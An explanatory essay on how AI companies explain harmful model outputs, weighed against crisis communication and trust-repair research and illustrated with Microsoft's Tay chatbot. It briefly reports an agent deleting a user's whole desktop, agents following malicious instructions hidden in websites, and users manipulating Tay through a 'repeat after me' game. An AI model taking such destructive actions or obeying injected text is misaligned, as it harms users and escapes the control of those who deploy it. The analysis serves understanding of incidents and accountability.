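# How AI developers explain harmful model outputs, judged against research on crisis communication

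## What does a developer have to explain when its model causes harm?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, images or actions. These outputs are harmful if they injure, endanger, defame or abuse someone, or could do so. A chatbot may give a user the wrong dose of a medicine, or accuse a named person of a crime that never happened. A model that works on someone's computer may delete their files.

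When a harmful output becomes public, the company behind the model often publishes a statement about what caused it, who is responsible and what will change. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found some communication from the responsible party in about half of 1,060 recorded AI incidents. Outsiders have little other information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models.

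### How a harmful output comes about

Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike. No one writes a rule for each answer, so engineers cannot look for the line of code that produced a bad one.

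OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons why training does not always produce that behaviour. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly when the situation changes.

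A company then builds a product around the model. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. It may add filters that block harmful requests or answers, and it decides what the model can access, such as the web or the user's files. The system prompt and these settings make up the configuration, which the company can change without retraining the model. The user's prompt comes last. Most prompts are ordinary requests, but some are jailbreaks, which people write to get around the model's safeguards.

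These layers can combine to cause harm. Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot on another company's model. A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a one-year-old, and types the child's weight in pounds where the chatbot expects kilograms. The chatbot recommends more than twice the right dose, and the child ends up in hospital. The parent made a mistake, but the pharmacy's system prompt also told the model to answer briefly and ask no questions, no filter compared the dose with the child's age, and training had not taught the model to query an implausible weight. If any one of these four things had been different, the child would probably not have been harmed.

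So a company that names one cause can be telling the truth while still choosing which cause to name. If the pharmacy mentions only the parent's typing error, it is using deflection, which means moving attention from its own decisions to another cause, whether or not that other cause is real. This choice affects attribution, which is people's judgement about what or who caused an event and could have prevented it, because they base that judgement on the causes they hear about. It also affects what gets fixed. Parents will go on mistyping numbers, but the pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt, and the company that trained the model can train it to ask.

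### Developer, deployer and user

The pharmacy case involves two companies. The developer builds and trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or service. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that the same organisation filled both roles in almost 45% of them.

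Companies use these words differently in their own documents, which can mislead readers. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a "developer" is a deployer, meaning a customer who builds on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI attributed an output to "developer instructions", it would mean a customer's instructions, not its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such customers "operators". According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), operators take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms when they accept the company's usage policies, while Anthropic remains "ultimately responsible" for the model. On that account, both companies can be responsible for the same output, so the developer is not cleared by blaming the deployer.

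The user knows least about what went into the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that users may not see the instructions a deployer has given the model. The parent in the example could not have known that the pharmacy had told the chatbot not to ask questions.

Harmful outputs now include actions as well as words. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer's file system, to pursue a goal with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does damage, and some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file on it. The user's prompt explains very little here, because the request was innocent and the damage depended on how the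 model interpreted it and on its permission to delete files. Strangers can also cause harm by hiding malicious instructions in a website, which the agent reads and follows.

OpenAI treats the file deletion as a case of a model pursuing the wrong objective. It distinguishes this from mistakes on a task the model understood, such as giving an incorrect dose, and from harm caused by obeying a harmful instruction. A useful statement makes clear which of these happened, because the remedies differ. For example, teaching the model to refuse more requests would not have prevented the deletion.

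### What a statement is for

A company may publish a statement to protect its reputation, to answer to the people harmed, or to help others prevent a repeat. Protecting a reputation is a legitimate aim. OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals for the Model Spec, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others, and acknowledges that its goals can conflict. The Model Spec is about how models should behave, but the conflict is at least as sharp in what a company says after something has gone wrong.

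Suppose the pharmacy announces that a customer entered the wrong weight. This is accurate and may well protect the pharmacy's name, but the parents will read it as blame, and a second pharmacy with the same system prompt will learn nothing from it. If the pharmacy instead apologises privately, pays the family's costs and publishes nothing, the family may be satisfied, but the second pharmacy still learns nothing. A full technical account, with the system prompt and the conversation, would help the second pharmacy most. It would also embarrass the company, and the parents might not want their conversation in public.

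Because a statement can succeed at one aim and fail at the others, it helps to put the same plain questions to each:

1. Does the company say what happened, and to whom?
2. Does it trace the cause back to its own decisions?
3. Does it offer those harmed anything?
4. Does it promise changes that outsiders can check?

The questions correspond closely to the four goals that Xiao and colleagues identified when they used theories of justice to sort real responses to AI incidents: acknowledging harm, attributing responsibility, providing remedies and enabling systemic change. The AI Incident Database uses a shorter list. According to Richards and colleagues, a response must at least acknowledge the incident, and may add what happened, why, and what the company is doing to prevent something similar. The list leaves out remedies for the injured, which is understandable because the founders modelled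 the database on aviation safety records and meant it for learning. A statement could therefore meet the database's standard without offering any remedy to the family in the pharmacy case.

A company can trace a cause back to its own decisions without taking all the blame. The pharmacy, for example, can mention the wrong weight as long as it also mentions the instruction to ask no questions. Outsiders can check a change through a published system prompt or a test that an independent laboratory can run again, but not from the statement "we have strengthened our safeguards" alone.

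### Microsoft's post about Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked like a young American woman and learned from its conversations with users. It soon posted racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft, which was both developer and deployer, shut the bot down after about 16 hours. Microsoft's first explanations were short. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson attributed the behaviour to "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. A day later, on 25 March, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer post, "Learning from Tay's introduction".

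Lee opened with a plain, unconditional apology. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", which did not represent what the company stood for, "nor how we designed Tay". But the apology was very general. Lee did not describe any of the tweets or mention anyone Tay had insulted, so a reader who had missed the news would not have learned what happened.

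The remark about design is open to doubt. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* traced many of the worst posts to a game called "repeat after me", in which a user dictated words and Tay posted them. One user turned to the game after failing to coax an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. If the game was a built-in function, as BuzzFeed News described it, Tay was working as designed when it repeated users' words.

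Lee also said that Tay was offline and that Microsoft would bring it back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. This promise depended on Microsoft's own confidence, which nobody outside the company could check.

Lee then recounted how Tay came about. Microsoft's XiaoIce chatbot had some 40 million users in China, and the company wanted to find out whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture. Its staff built in filters, ran user studies and stress-tested Tay. Once they "got comfortable" with the results, they wanted a broader group of users, and Twitter was "the logical place" to find a massive one. This passage includes all the company's own decisions, most importantly the decision to expose a bot that learned from strangers to so many of them at once. However, Lee presented these decisions as evidence of care rather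 than as causes of the harm. Richards and colleagues object in particular to the word "logical". Most people accept that developers learn by gradually adding users, but in their view the wording also implies a much more contentious idea, that a "massive" group is the right next step.

Lee turned to the cause only after this. In the first 24 hours, he wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. There is good support for this in BuzzFeed News, which found that groups from the message boards 4chan and 8chan had set out to trick the bot. But it also described people who joined in once they noticed that Tay would say almost anything, which sounds less organised than an attack. The trick also took no skill. Lee never said what the vulnerability was. A company has good reason not to disclose a vulnerability that others could still use, but Tay was already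 offline. BuzzFeed News described the trick that same week, so other developers could learn more from its report than from Microsoft.

Lee then went well beyond the spokesperson's version, admitting "a critical oversight" and writing that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Microsoft had blamed its users the day before, and now it publicly accepted that it should have foreseen what they would do. But Lee accepted responsibility only for that failure of foresight, not for the choice of Twitter or for the filters. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that the filters covered vulgarity and the like but gave no protection against people who set out to corrupt the bot. In Microsoft's favour, its similar bots in China and Japan had not met with such attacks. Yet the company had launched Tay precisely to see what would happen in a different culture,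 so that experience was a weak reason to expect the same result.

Lee ended the post by saying that Microsoft was working on the specific vulnerability. He wrote that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people, so the challenges are as much social as technical, and that no one can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. That may well be true, but this particular mistake harmed the people whom Tay abused, and Lee offered them nothing beyond the opening apology. He also didn't describe a fix. Richards and colleagues count the post among the very few official responses in their data, and criticise those responses for expressing an intention to learn without specifying what the company was learning or would do differently.

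Five days later Tay was back on Twitter. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes the bot getting stuck in a loop, talking to itself, and tweeting about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft took it down again and said, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *TayTweets*, that Tay had been "inadvertently activated" during testing. By that account Microsoft had not broken its promise to wait until it was confident. But its testing had let the bot reach the public by accident, and the short quotation includes no explanation of how that happened or what would prevent it from happening again.

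## How do people assign blame, and what does the theory advise companies to say?

Within about a week, Microsoft publicly blamed Tay's behaviour first on an attack by users and then, when the bot returned, on a test that had switched it on by accident. What people believe caused such an incident affects how angry they are with the company and whether they expect more trouble. Psychologists study these judgements in attribution theory. Public relations scholars have used it, along with older work on how accused people defend themselves, to advise companies on what to say. The most widely used advice comes from situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), which Timothy Coombs began to develop in the 1990s.

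### How people judge a cause

The psychologist Bernard Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, argued that the causes people see behind success and failure share three properties: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it lasts), and controllability (whether someone could have acted otherwise).

People look for causes mainly when something is bad and unexpected. Weiner (2018) gives the example of a driver who wonders why a car fails to start, but never why it starts. A harmful answer from a chatbot that usually behaves well is also bad and unexpected.

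Blame depends most on controllability. We tend to be angry with a capable student who fails after skipping classes, and sorry for one who fails for lack of aptitude. People also react more harshly to obesity when they attribute it to overeating rather than genes. Stability affects what people expect to happen next. Someone who fails at a task of skill expects to fail again, but someone who guesses a coin toss wrongly does not expect to be wrong next time, because luck changes.

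It is easy to confuse where a cause lies with whether it will last. According to Weiner, the psychologist Julian Rotter explained the coin-toss result by whether the cause was inside or outside the person, when he should have considered whether it would last. A company can make the same mistake. If it says that malicious users caused a harmful output, people who accept this outside cause may be less angry with it. But there will still be malicious users next month, so the explanation gives people no reason to expect fewer harmful outputs. A filter that failed for an hour is a more embarrassing cause because it lies inside the company, but it is temporary if the company has repaired the filter.

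People can agree on a cause and still disagree about its properties. Someone who thinks nobody could have predicted the attack on Tay will see it as uncontrollable, while someone who thinks any public bot will attract pranksters will see it as controllable. When Peter Lee admitted "a critical oversight", he moved Microsoft's explanation closer to the second view.

### What accused companies say

Under the image repair theory William Benoit describes in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (1997), an accusation threatens a company's image only if an audience believes both that what happened was offensive and that the company is responsible for it. The audience's beliefs matter more here than the truth. A company can defend itself by disputing either belief, promising to put things right or asking forgiveness, and Benoit sorts the possible defences into five groups. Microsoft's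 few statements about Tay include an example from each group.

| Group | What the company does | Example from the Tay case |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Says that it did nothing wrong, or that someone else is to blame | A spokesperson attributed Tay's behaviour to a coordinated effort by users |
| Evasion of responsibility | Pleads provocation, lack of information or control, accident or good intentions | Microsoft said that it had reactivated Tay inadvertently |
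| Reducing offensiveness | Recalls its good qualities, plays down the harm, compares it with something worse, puts it in a larger context, attacks the accuser or pays compensation | Lee described the filters, the user studies and the success of XiaoIce in China |
| Corrective action | Promises to repair the damage or prevent a repeat | Lee said that Microsoft was working on the vulnerability |
| Mortification | Confesses and apologises | Lee apologised and accepted responsibility for the oversight |

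The list is neutral about honesty, but Benoit advises that a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, because this is morally right and because a false denial can badly damage its credibility if the truth comes out. Benoit acknowledges that an admission may invite lawsuits, so the company has to decide which matters more.

Blaming someone else sometimes works. It worked for the makers of the painkiller Tylenol after a stranger poisoned some of its capsules. They also introduced tamper-resistant packaging and, after a second poisoning, phased out the capsules. Exxon was in a weaker position when it blamed the captain of the Exxon Valdez for the tanker's oil spill, since Exxon had hired him and given him command. The Tylenol case is a good model for AI developers, who also face outsiders who misuse the product on purpose, because the company changed the part of the product it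 controlled even though an outsider was to blame.

This advice rests on case studies, which cannot show what would have happened if the company had said something else. *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises* calls the choice between strategies a fundamental open question. *Prescribing versus describing* reports an experiment that compared all five groups of strategies in a single crisis over a harmful product. Reducing offensiveness earned the company better ratings than apology or corrective action. But the reducing-offensiveness group includes both paying victims and playing down their injuries, so the finding is a poor guide to what a company should say.

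### How SCCT matches the response to the crisis

Coombs wanted to work out which response suits which crisis. The Institute for Public Relations' *Crisis Management and Communications* contains ten guidelines from this research.

The theory advises a company to start with the base response, which it owes to everyone the crisis has harmed or might harm. The company first tells people how to protect themselves, which Coombs calls instructing information. It also gives adjusting information, which helps people cope, by expressing sympathy, explaining what happened and what it is doing about it, and offering counselling where needed. The Institute for Public Relations recommends a first statement within an hour, so the company will often have to speak before it knows the cause.

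The company then works out how much responsibility people assign to it, judging by how the news media and others describe the crisis. SCCT has three types:

- In a victim crisis, people see the company as having very little responsibility. Examples are a natural disaster, a false rumour, or an outsider who tampers with a product.
- In an accidental crisis, they assign it some responsibility, for instance when a technical failure makes a product unsafe.
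- In a preventable crisis, they assign it a great deal, because an employee's error made the product unsafe or because managers put people at risk.

The difference between technical and human error is hard to apply to an AI model. A harmful answer can look like a technical failure because no person wrote it, or like human error because people chose the training data, the system prompt and the filters. A company could honestly describe many harmful outputs either way, and the two descriptions lead to different advice.

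Next, the company considers its past. People hold a company more responsible for a crisis if it has had a similar one before or has a poor reputation. Coombs found this effect even for victim crises in an experiment with 321 students and community members, which Page (2018) describes in *Measuring a World in Crisis*.

The company chooses a strategy to protect its reputation only after that. It can deny, by saying there is no crisis, attacking the accuser or blaming an outsider. It can diminish, by offering an excuse or playing down the damage. It can rebuild, by apologising or paying compensation. It can also bolster any of these by praising the people affected or reminding them of its good works. In general, the more responsible people hold the company, the more it should do for the victims.

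### One case under three explanations

In the earlier example, an online pharmacy's chatbot recommended more than twice the right dose of fever medicine for a one-year-old. Whatever the cause, the pharmacy should first tell parents not to follow the chatbot's doses, and to call a doctor if they already have. It should also say that a child is in hospital, express sympathy and switch off the chatbot's advice on doses. The rest of its statement should depend on which explanation people accept.

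| Explanation that people accept | Type of crisis | What the pharmacy adds to the base response | What it adds if a similar case has happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent typed the weight in the wrong unit | Victim | Nothing | An excuse, or an argument that the damage was limited |
| The model failed in a way that the pharmacy did not expect | Accidental | An excuse, or an argument that the damage was limited | An apology, compensation or both |
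| The pharmacy told the chatbot to ask no questions | Preventable | An apology, compensation or both | The same |

Coombs's list of crises does not include a customer's innocent mistake. The closest entry is tampering by an outsider, which fits awkwardly because the pharmacy would count as the victim while a child is in hospital. However, Coombs also recommends compensation whenever victims suffer serious harm, so the pharmacy should pay the family under all three explanations.

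All three explanations are true, so the pharmacy's obligations under SCCT depend on which one people hear, probably from the pharmacy itself. If the pharmacy mentions only the typing error and people believe that explanation, the case becomes a victim crisis, which requires the fewest concessions.

Coombs does not recommend this. An early version of SCCT matched denial to victim crises, but in *State of Crisis Communication* Coombs reserves it for rumours and misinformation. Blaming an outsider counts as denial in SCCT, and if the company turns out to share even a little of the responsibility, having denied it makes the damage worse. This is a good reason for candour when people are likely to find out. But customers usually cannot see a system prompt, so the argument is much weaker for the pharmacy, which may reasonably expect that nobody will ever learn about its instruction.

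### Does matching work?

*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined the results of 35 investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and early 2015. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Attributed responsibility and reputation correlated at −.54, so the more people blamed a company, the worse they thought of it. Using the response that SCCT recommends had a weaker correlation with better reputation, at .23. Squaring these figures gives a rough measure of their size. Blame is associated with about 29% of the differences in reputation, and using the recommended response with about 5%.

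The first result supports the basic idea of SCCT, although the influence probably runs in both directions, since people also assign more blame to companies they already dislike. The second result counts against the guidelines, but it varied with the kind of participants and with how researchers measured reputation. The studies of non-students are too imprecise to show whether matching works for them. Page reports a correlation of .11 for this group, with a 95% confidence interval from −.01 to .24, which includes both zero and .23. Page therefore goes too far in concluding that the predictions hold only among students.

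Coombs replied in the same issue of the journal with *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, accepting that every theory has boundaries and welcoming the analysis as a way to find out when SCCT works and when companies have better options. According to Page, Coombs also conceded that the reputation strategies would never have a large effect.

An experiment by Claeys and Cauberghe, which Page also describes, may have found one such limit. The researchers told 274 people in Belgium about a fictional company that had polluted drinking water, either in the neighbouring Netherlands or in India. The recommended strategy improved attitudes to the company when the pollution was close to home or when the company used unemotional language. Otherwise it made no difference. If this holds more widely, matching the response to the crisis matters most to people who feel the harm could affect them.

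Other researchers have asked whether a company that gives the base response also needs a reputation strategy. Kim and Sung had 242 undergraduates read about an invented food company whose product had become deadly through either tampering or unsanitary conditions. According to Page, the base response had the largest effect on how much participants blamed the company, what they thought of it and whether they would buy from it. Adding a reputation strategy changed very little, and in the tampering case a denial added nothing. Park found a similar pattern among 301 members of an online consumer panel, who read about a chemical leak from an invented clothing company. Those who saw the base response thought better of the company than those who saw only a reminder of its good works or no response.

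Kim and Sung also found that denial reduced blame more than an apology did. Coombs considers such comparisons a mistake, because denial protects a company for as long as people believe it, and an experiment that ends before the truth comes out cannot measure what happens afterwards. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to experiments that support SCCT if they also measure opinions only once.

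Page's own experiment, for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, was much larger. Page recruited 1,000 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They read about a potentially deadly fire in a company's building. In one version, lightning started the fire and a false rumour blamed the company. In the other, the chief executive started it to collect insurance money. The company then either denied responsibility or apologised. Page counted denying the rumour and apologising for the arson as matched responses. The experiment also varied how severe the crisis was and whether the company gave instructing information, adjusting information, both or neither.

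Matching explained 0.5% of the variation in the company's reputation, adjusting information 0.9%, and instructing information 13.7%. Only instructing information measurably reduced blame, and that effect was tiny.

The result for matching is surprising because some of the mismatches were extreme. One group of participants read a company's denial of an arson that its chief executive had committed. But Page also counted an apology for the lightning fire as a mismatch, and readers may not hold an unnecessary apology against a company. Combining the two kinds of mismatch could have hidden any damage from denying the arson.

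Page does not conclude that reputation messages are useless. Participants' ratings of the company's message strongly predicted their ratings of the company, and Page suggests that seeming responsible and sincere matters more than choosing the right strategy. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. Someone who finds a company's statement responsible and sincere has already formed a good opinion of the company, so the two ratings measure nearly the same thing.

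The experiment covered a single crisis and measured opinions immediately after participants had read about it, but three separate experiments have now produced consistent results on the base response. Telling people how to stay safe is also the part of SCCT that most clearly helps them, so here the company's interest and the public's largely coincide.

### What reputation scores leave out

All these tests measure what people think of a company. Participants using one common scale, which Coombs and Holladay developed, rate how far they agree with statements such as "The company is basically honest", which shows whether the company seems honest. Researchers often invent the company to keep existing opinions out of the results. They also decide what really happened and tell the participants, which is how Page's participants knew about the lightning and the arson. Nobody tells a member of the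 public who reads a developer's statement what really happened, so a false explanation that nobody can check might score very well.

Recent studies have looked beyond reputation, but still mainly at outcomes that matter to the organisation. Jiang, Kamarudin and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Crisis Response Strategies and Behavioral Intentions*, reviewed 33 studies published since 2019, in which SCCT was by far the most common theory. The outcomes included whether people intended to buy from an organisation, support it or recommend it. The participants in the experiments on matching and the base response were readers whom the crisis had not hurt, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether the parents in the pharmacy case would find a statement adequate, or whether it would help them understand what happened to their child.

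The guidelines also don't require an explanation detailed enough for others to use. A company should describe its corrective action, but adjusting information is meant to reassure people that the company is back in control, and a vague promise might do that.

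## When do apologies restore trust, and does it help to speak first?

The experiments on SCCT mostly measured what people thought of a company overall. Researchers who work on trust repair study what makes people willing to rely on someone again after being let down. Most of their studies are about individuals, such as a job applicant with a complaint on her record. An apology helped some of these people and hurt others, depending on whether the complaint was about their skill or their honesty.

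### Lack of skill and lack of honesty

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials after breaches of trust that people blame on a lack of skill (competence failures) and those they blame on dishonesty or bad values (integrity failures).

People infer more from one dishonest act than from one mistake. A good accountant can get a tax return wrong, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so they take one fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty. Years of honest work afterwards do little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

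An apology confirms guilt, but it also signals an intention to do better. Admitting a competence failure does little damage, and people can believe the promise to improve, whereas admitting an integrity failure is very damaging and few people believe the promise. Kim and colleagues therefore expected apology to work better for competence failures and denial for integrity failures.

In one experiment, 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, each played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched one of four versions of a filmed interview. In every version, the recruiter told the candidate that people at her last firm had accused her of understating a client's capital gains on a tax return. In two versions the accusation was that she did not know the tax rules well enough, and in the other two that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, accepting responsibility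 and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

In a second experiment, 444 other students saw the same films and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had found her guilty or innocent. The table shows two of the ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, guilt unknown | Hiring, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt proved | Hiring, guilt proved |
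|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| She did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| She did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When students didn't know whether she was guilty, the results largely matched the prediction. Apology worked better than denial after the accusation of ignorance, although the gain in hiring was small. After the accusation of fraud, denial was clearly more effective. The same pattern appeared in how much responsibility students would give her, but not in how competent they thought she was or how willing they were to take a risk on her.

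Neither an apology nor a denial fully restored trust. In a pilot with 71 students, the average hiring rating was about 5 before the accusation. It fell to 3.26 after an accusation of ignorance and to 2.00 after an accusation of fraud. In the main experiment, ratings after an apology or a denial were between the pilot's ratings from before and after the accusation.

Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, used the same story with 189 students, but the candidate always apologised, either taking the blame or attributing the error to outside causes. Taking the blame repaired trust better after the competence failure, while pointing to outside causes worked better after the integrity failure. Kim and colleagues conclude that an integrity failure is so damaging that even an excuse people are likely to doubt may be worth making.

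Saying nothing is a poor choice in both situations. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested reticence, which means declining to confirm or deny an accusation, in two laboratory experiments with participants from two countries. Reticence lacks the advantages of both a denial, which disputes guilt, and an apology, which promises improvement. Yet Xiao and colleagues found that silence is common after AI incidents. The companies may have judged that few people would ask them for comment, whereas the candidate in the film could not assume this.

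### Why a company might prefer to look incompetent

The tax return was equally wrong in every version of the film, and only the explanation for it changed. A candidate who admitted ignorance received an integrity rating of 5.32. One who admitted making the error on purpose received 2.73, and even one who denied making it on purpose received only 4.39. Someone who has to admit an error therefore has a strong reason to describe it as a lack of skill, although people will then think less of her ability. The candidate's competence rating was 4.56 when she admitted ignorance and 5.74 when she admitted making the error on purpose.

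Companies have the same incentive. If the online pharmacy told its chatbot not to ask questions because nobody had thought about parents who type a weight in pounds, that is a competence failure. If a staff pharmacist had warned about this and managers kept the instruction because short conversations sold more medicine, it is an integrity failure, even though the system prompt and the child's injury are the same. In either case, the pharmacy could announce that "a technical fault in our chatbot led to an incorrect dose", and readers would probably assume it was a competence failure.

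This is particularly easy for an AI company, because some technical description of a harmful output is nearly always true. The model got the weight wrong, and the filter missed the dose. Readers can only tell the two kinds of failure apart if they know whether anyone at the company saw the risk before release and what they did about it. Peter Lee's post about Tay addressed this by admitting an oversight, which is a competence failure. There is no evidence that this was untrue, but readers had only Lee's word for what Microsoft had foreseen.

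The second experiment shows how risky a false denial is. When the candidate denied an accusation of ignorance and the board then found her guilty, her integrity was rated 2.62, compared with 4.60 when she apologised. That is about as low as the rating for a candidate found guilty of deliberate fraud. The wording of the memo may have exaggerated the effect, because it mentioned evidence of "malfeasance", a word that suggests wrongdoing, even when the accusation was only about ignorance.

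Lying made almost no difference to a guilty candidate's perceived integrity, which was already very low. Kim and colleagues emphasise this and worry that managers reward liars by punishing them little more than people who confess. But students in their experiment rated the guilty candidate 4.07 for hiring if she had confessed to fraud and 2.82 if she had denied it. Hiring was the closest thing in the experiment to a real decision, so the lie did seriously hurt her chances once it came out.

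Apologizing can also backfire if the accusation is false. When the board cleared the candidate of fraud, her hiring rating was 5.67 if she had denied the accusation but only 4.38 if she had apologized. A company that does not yet know what caused a harmful output therefore has good reason to express concern and help people stay safe, as SCCT recommends, before it accepts or rejects a particular accusation.

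The experiments didn't test the case that matters most for a misleading technical explanation, in which someone apologises for incompetence and evidence of deliberate wrongdoing comes out later. The penalty for false denials suggests that trust would fall sharply, but these results don't show by how much.

It is also uncertain how well the findings carry over from a person to a company. Fuoli et al. found that denial outperformed apology for a company. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* had more mixed results. It compared an organisation's apology for an ethical failure with an excuse and with a refusal to accept guilt, in an experiment with 368 participants. Participants found the apology more credible, which helped to repair trust, but the apology also hindered repair, probably because it confirmed that the organisation was responsible. So neither apology nor denial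 reliably restores trust in a company after an ethical failure, and the best response may depend on how believable the denial is.

### Which parts of an apology matter

Apologies differ a good deal in what they include. In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested six components that earlier research had identified: regret, an explanation of what went wrong, an acknowledgement of responsibility, a declaration of repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness.

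*The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a summary from Ohio State University, describes two experiments based on the same story of the tax accountant, now with a male candidate. In the first, 333 adults recruited online read only a description of which components the apology contained. In the second, 422 undergraduates read an actual apology of one to six sentences. For example, the sentence acknowledging responsibility began "I was wrong in what I did". Both groups rated how effective, credible and adequate the apology would be, on a scale from 1 to 5.

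Apologies with more components received better ratings. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, followed by offering repair. Regret, explanation and repentance came next and mattered about equally, while asking for forgiveness mattered least. The order was the same for competence and integrity failures, but participants found every apology less convincing when the candidate had knowingly filed an incorrect tax return.

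By this standard, Lee's post was a fairly good apology. It included the most important component, but it offered no repair and only a vague explanation. Explanation ranks low, yet other developers learn far more from it than from any expression of regret. A company that followed the ranking closely would focus on accepting responsibility and offering repair, and could leave the cause vague without losing much approval.

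The ratings also don't directly measure whether trust was restored. Participants judged whether an apology would work, but did not have to decide whether to hire the candidate. They also judged an offer of repair without learning whether he kept it. Lewicki says such an offer is valuable because "talk is cheap" and a promise to fix things commits the speaker to action, but the offer is also only talk until someone carries it out.

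### Apologies to Uber riders

Some economists use how easy it is to apologize to explain when apologies work at all. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) begins with a customer who does not know whether a company is good or bad. After a late taxi ride, for example, the customer cannot tell whether the company is unreliable or the traffic was unusual.

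Suppose that b₁ is the customer's confidence that the company is good if it apologises, and b₀ is the same confidence if it does not. F(b) is the probability that a customer with confidence b stays, π is the profit from a customer who stays, and κ is the cost of the apology. The company should apologise only if

π × [F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ.

In words, the profit from the extra customers who stay has to exceed the cost of apologising. If apologising costs nothing, both good and bad companies will apologise, so customers learn nothing from an apology and b₁ is no higher than b₀. Customers can learn something from a costly apology because it pays off mainly for good companies. A bad company gains less by persuading customers to stay, because they will soon have more late rides and leave anyway.

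The economists tested this on about 1.5 million Uber riders in large American markets in 2017. Riders entered the experiment when they arrived much later than Uber had estimated, usually by 10 to 15 minutes or more, which was true of roughly the latest 5% of trips in each city. Uber's records suggested that riders with trips this late later spent 5–10% less than similar riders whose trips had been on time.

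An hour after the late trip, Uber emailed most of the riders one of seven messages, while a control group received nothing. One message contained only a $5 coupon, and the other six contained one of three apologies, with or without the coupon. The basic apology acknowledged that the delay was "not ok", the second admitted that the wrong estimate was Uber's fault, and the third said that Uber was working hard to provide reliable arrival times. The researchers then tracked the riders' spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons.

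In the first week, riders who received only the coupon spent about 1.5% more than the control group, after adjustment for differences between riders. Adding the basic apology to the coupon did not change the effect. None of the three apologies had a reliable effect without a coupon, and after 84 days the riders who had received only an apology were, as a group, spending slightly less than those who had received no message. Even the coupon recovered only a small part of the 5–10% that Uber lost after a very late trip.

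The difference between the effects of coupons and apologies is less clear in the unadjusted figures. Average spending in the first week was $45.42 in the control group and about $45.74 in both the coupon-only and apology-only groups. New Uber customers were distributed slightly unevenly across the groups, which is a reason to prefer the adjusted results, and Halperin and colleagues report similar findings when they exclude those customers. But all the differences are small, and detecting them required a very large sample.

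Uber was also sending $5 coupons at random, and their estimated effect on spending was about 8 percentage points worse than that of coupons sent after a late ride. The comparison is imperfect because riders could use the random coupons several times but only within a week. An independent experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, also found that a $5 coupon worked after a bad ride but not when sent at random, and that an apology alone had no significant effect. However, Via's coupons helped after late pickups and made no difference after late arrivals, the kind of delay tested at Uber.

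Some riders had a second or third late trip, and Uber apologised again to a random half of them. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. Riders who received a third one spent less and took fewer trips in the following week than riders who had also had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues' explanation is that customers treat an apology as a promise, which Uber breaks if it is late again.

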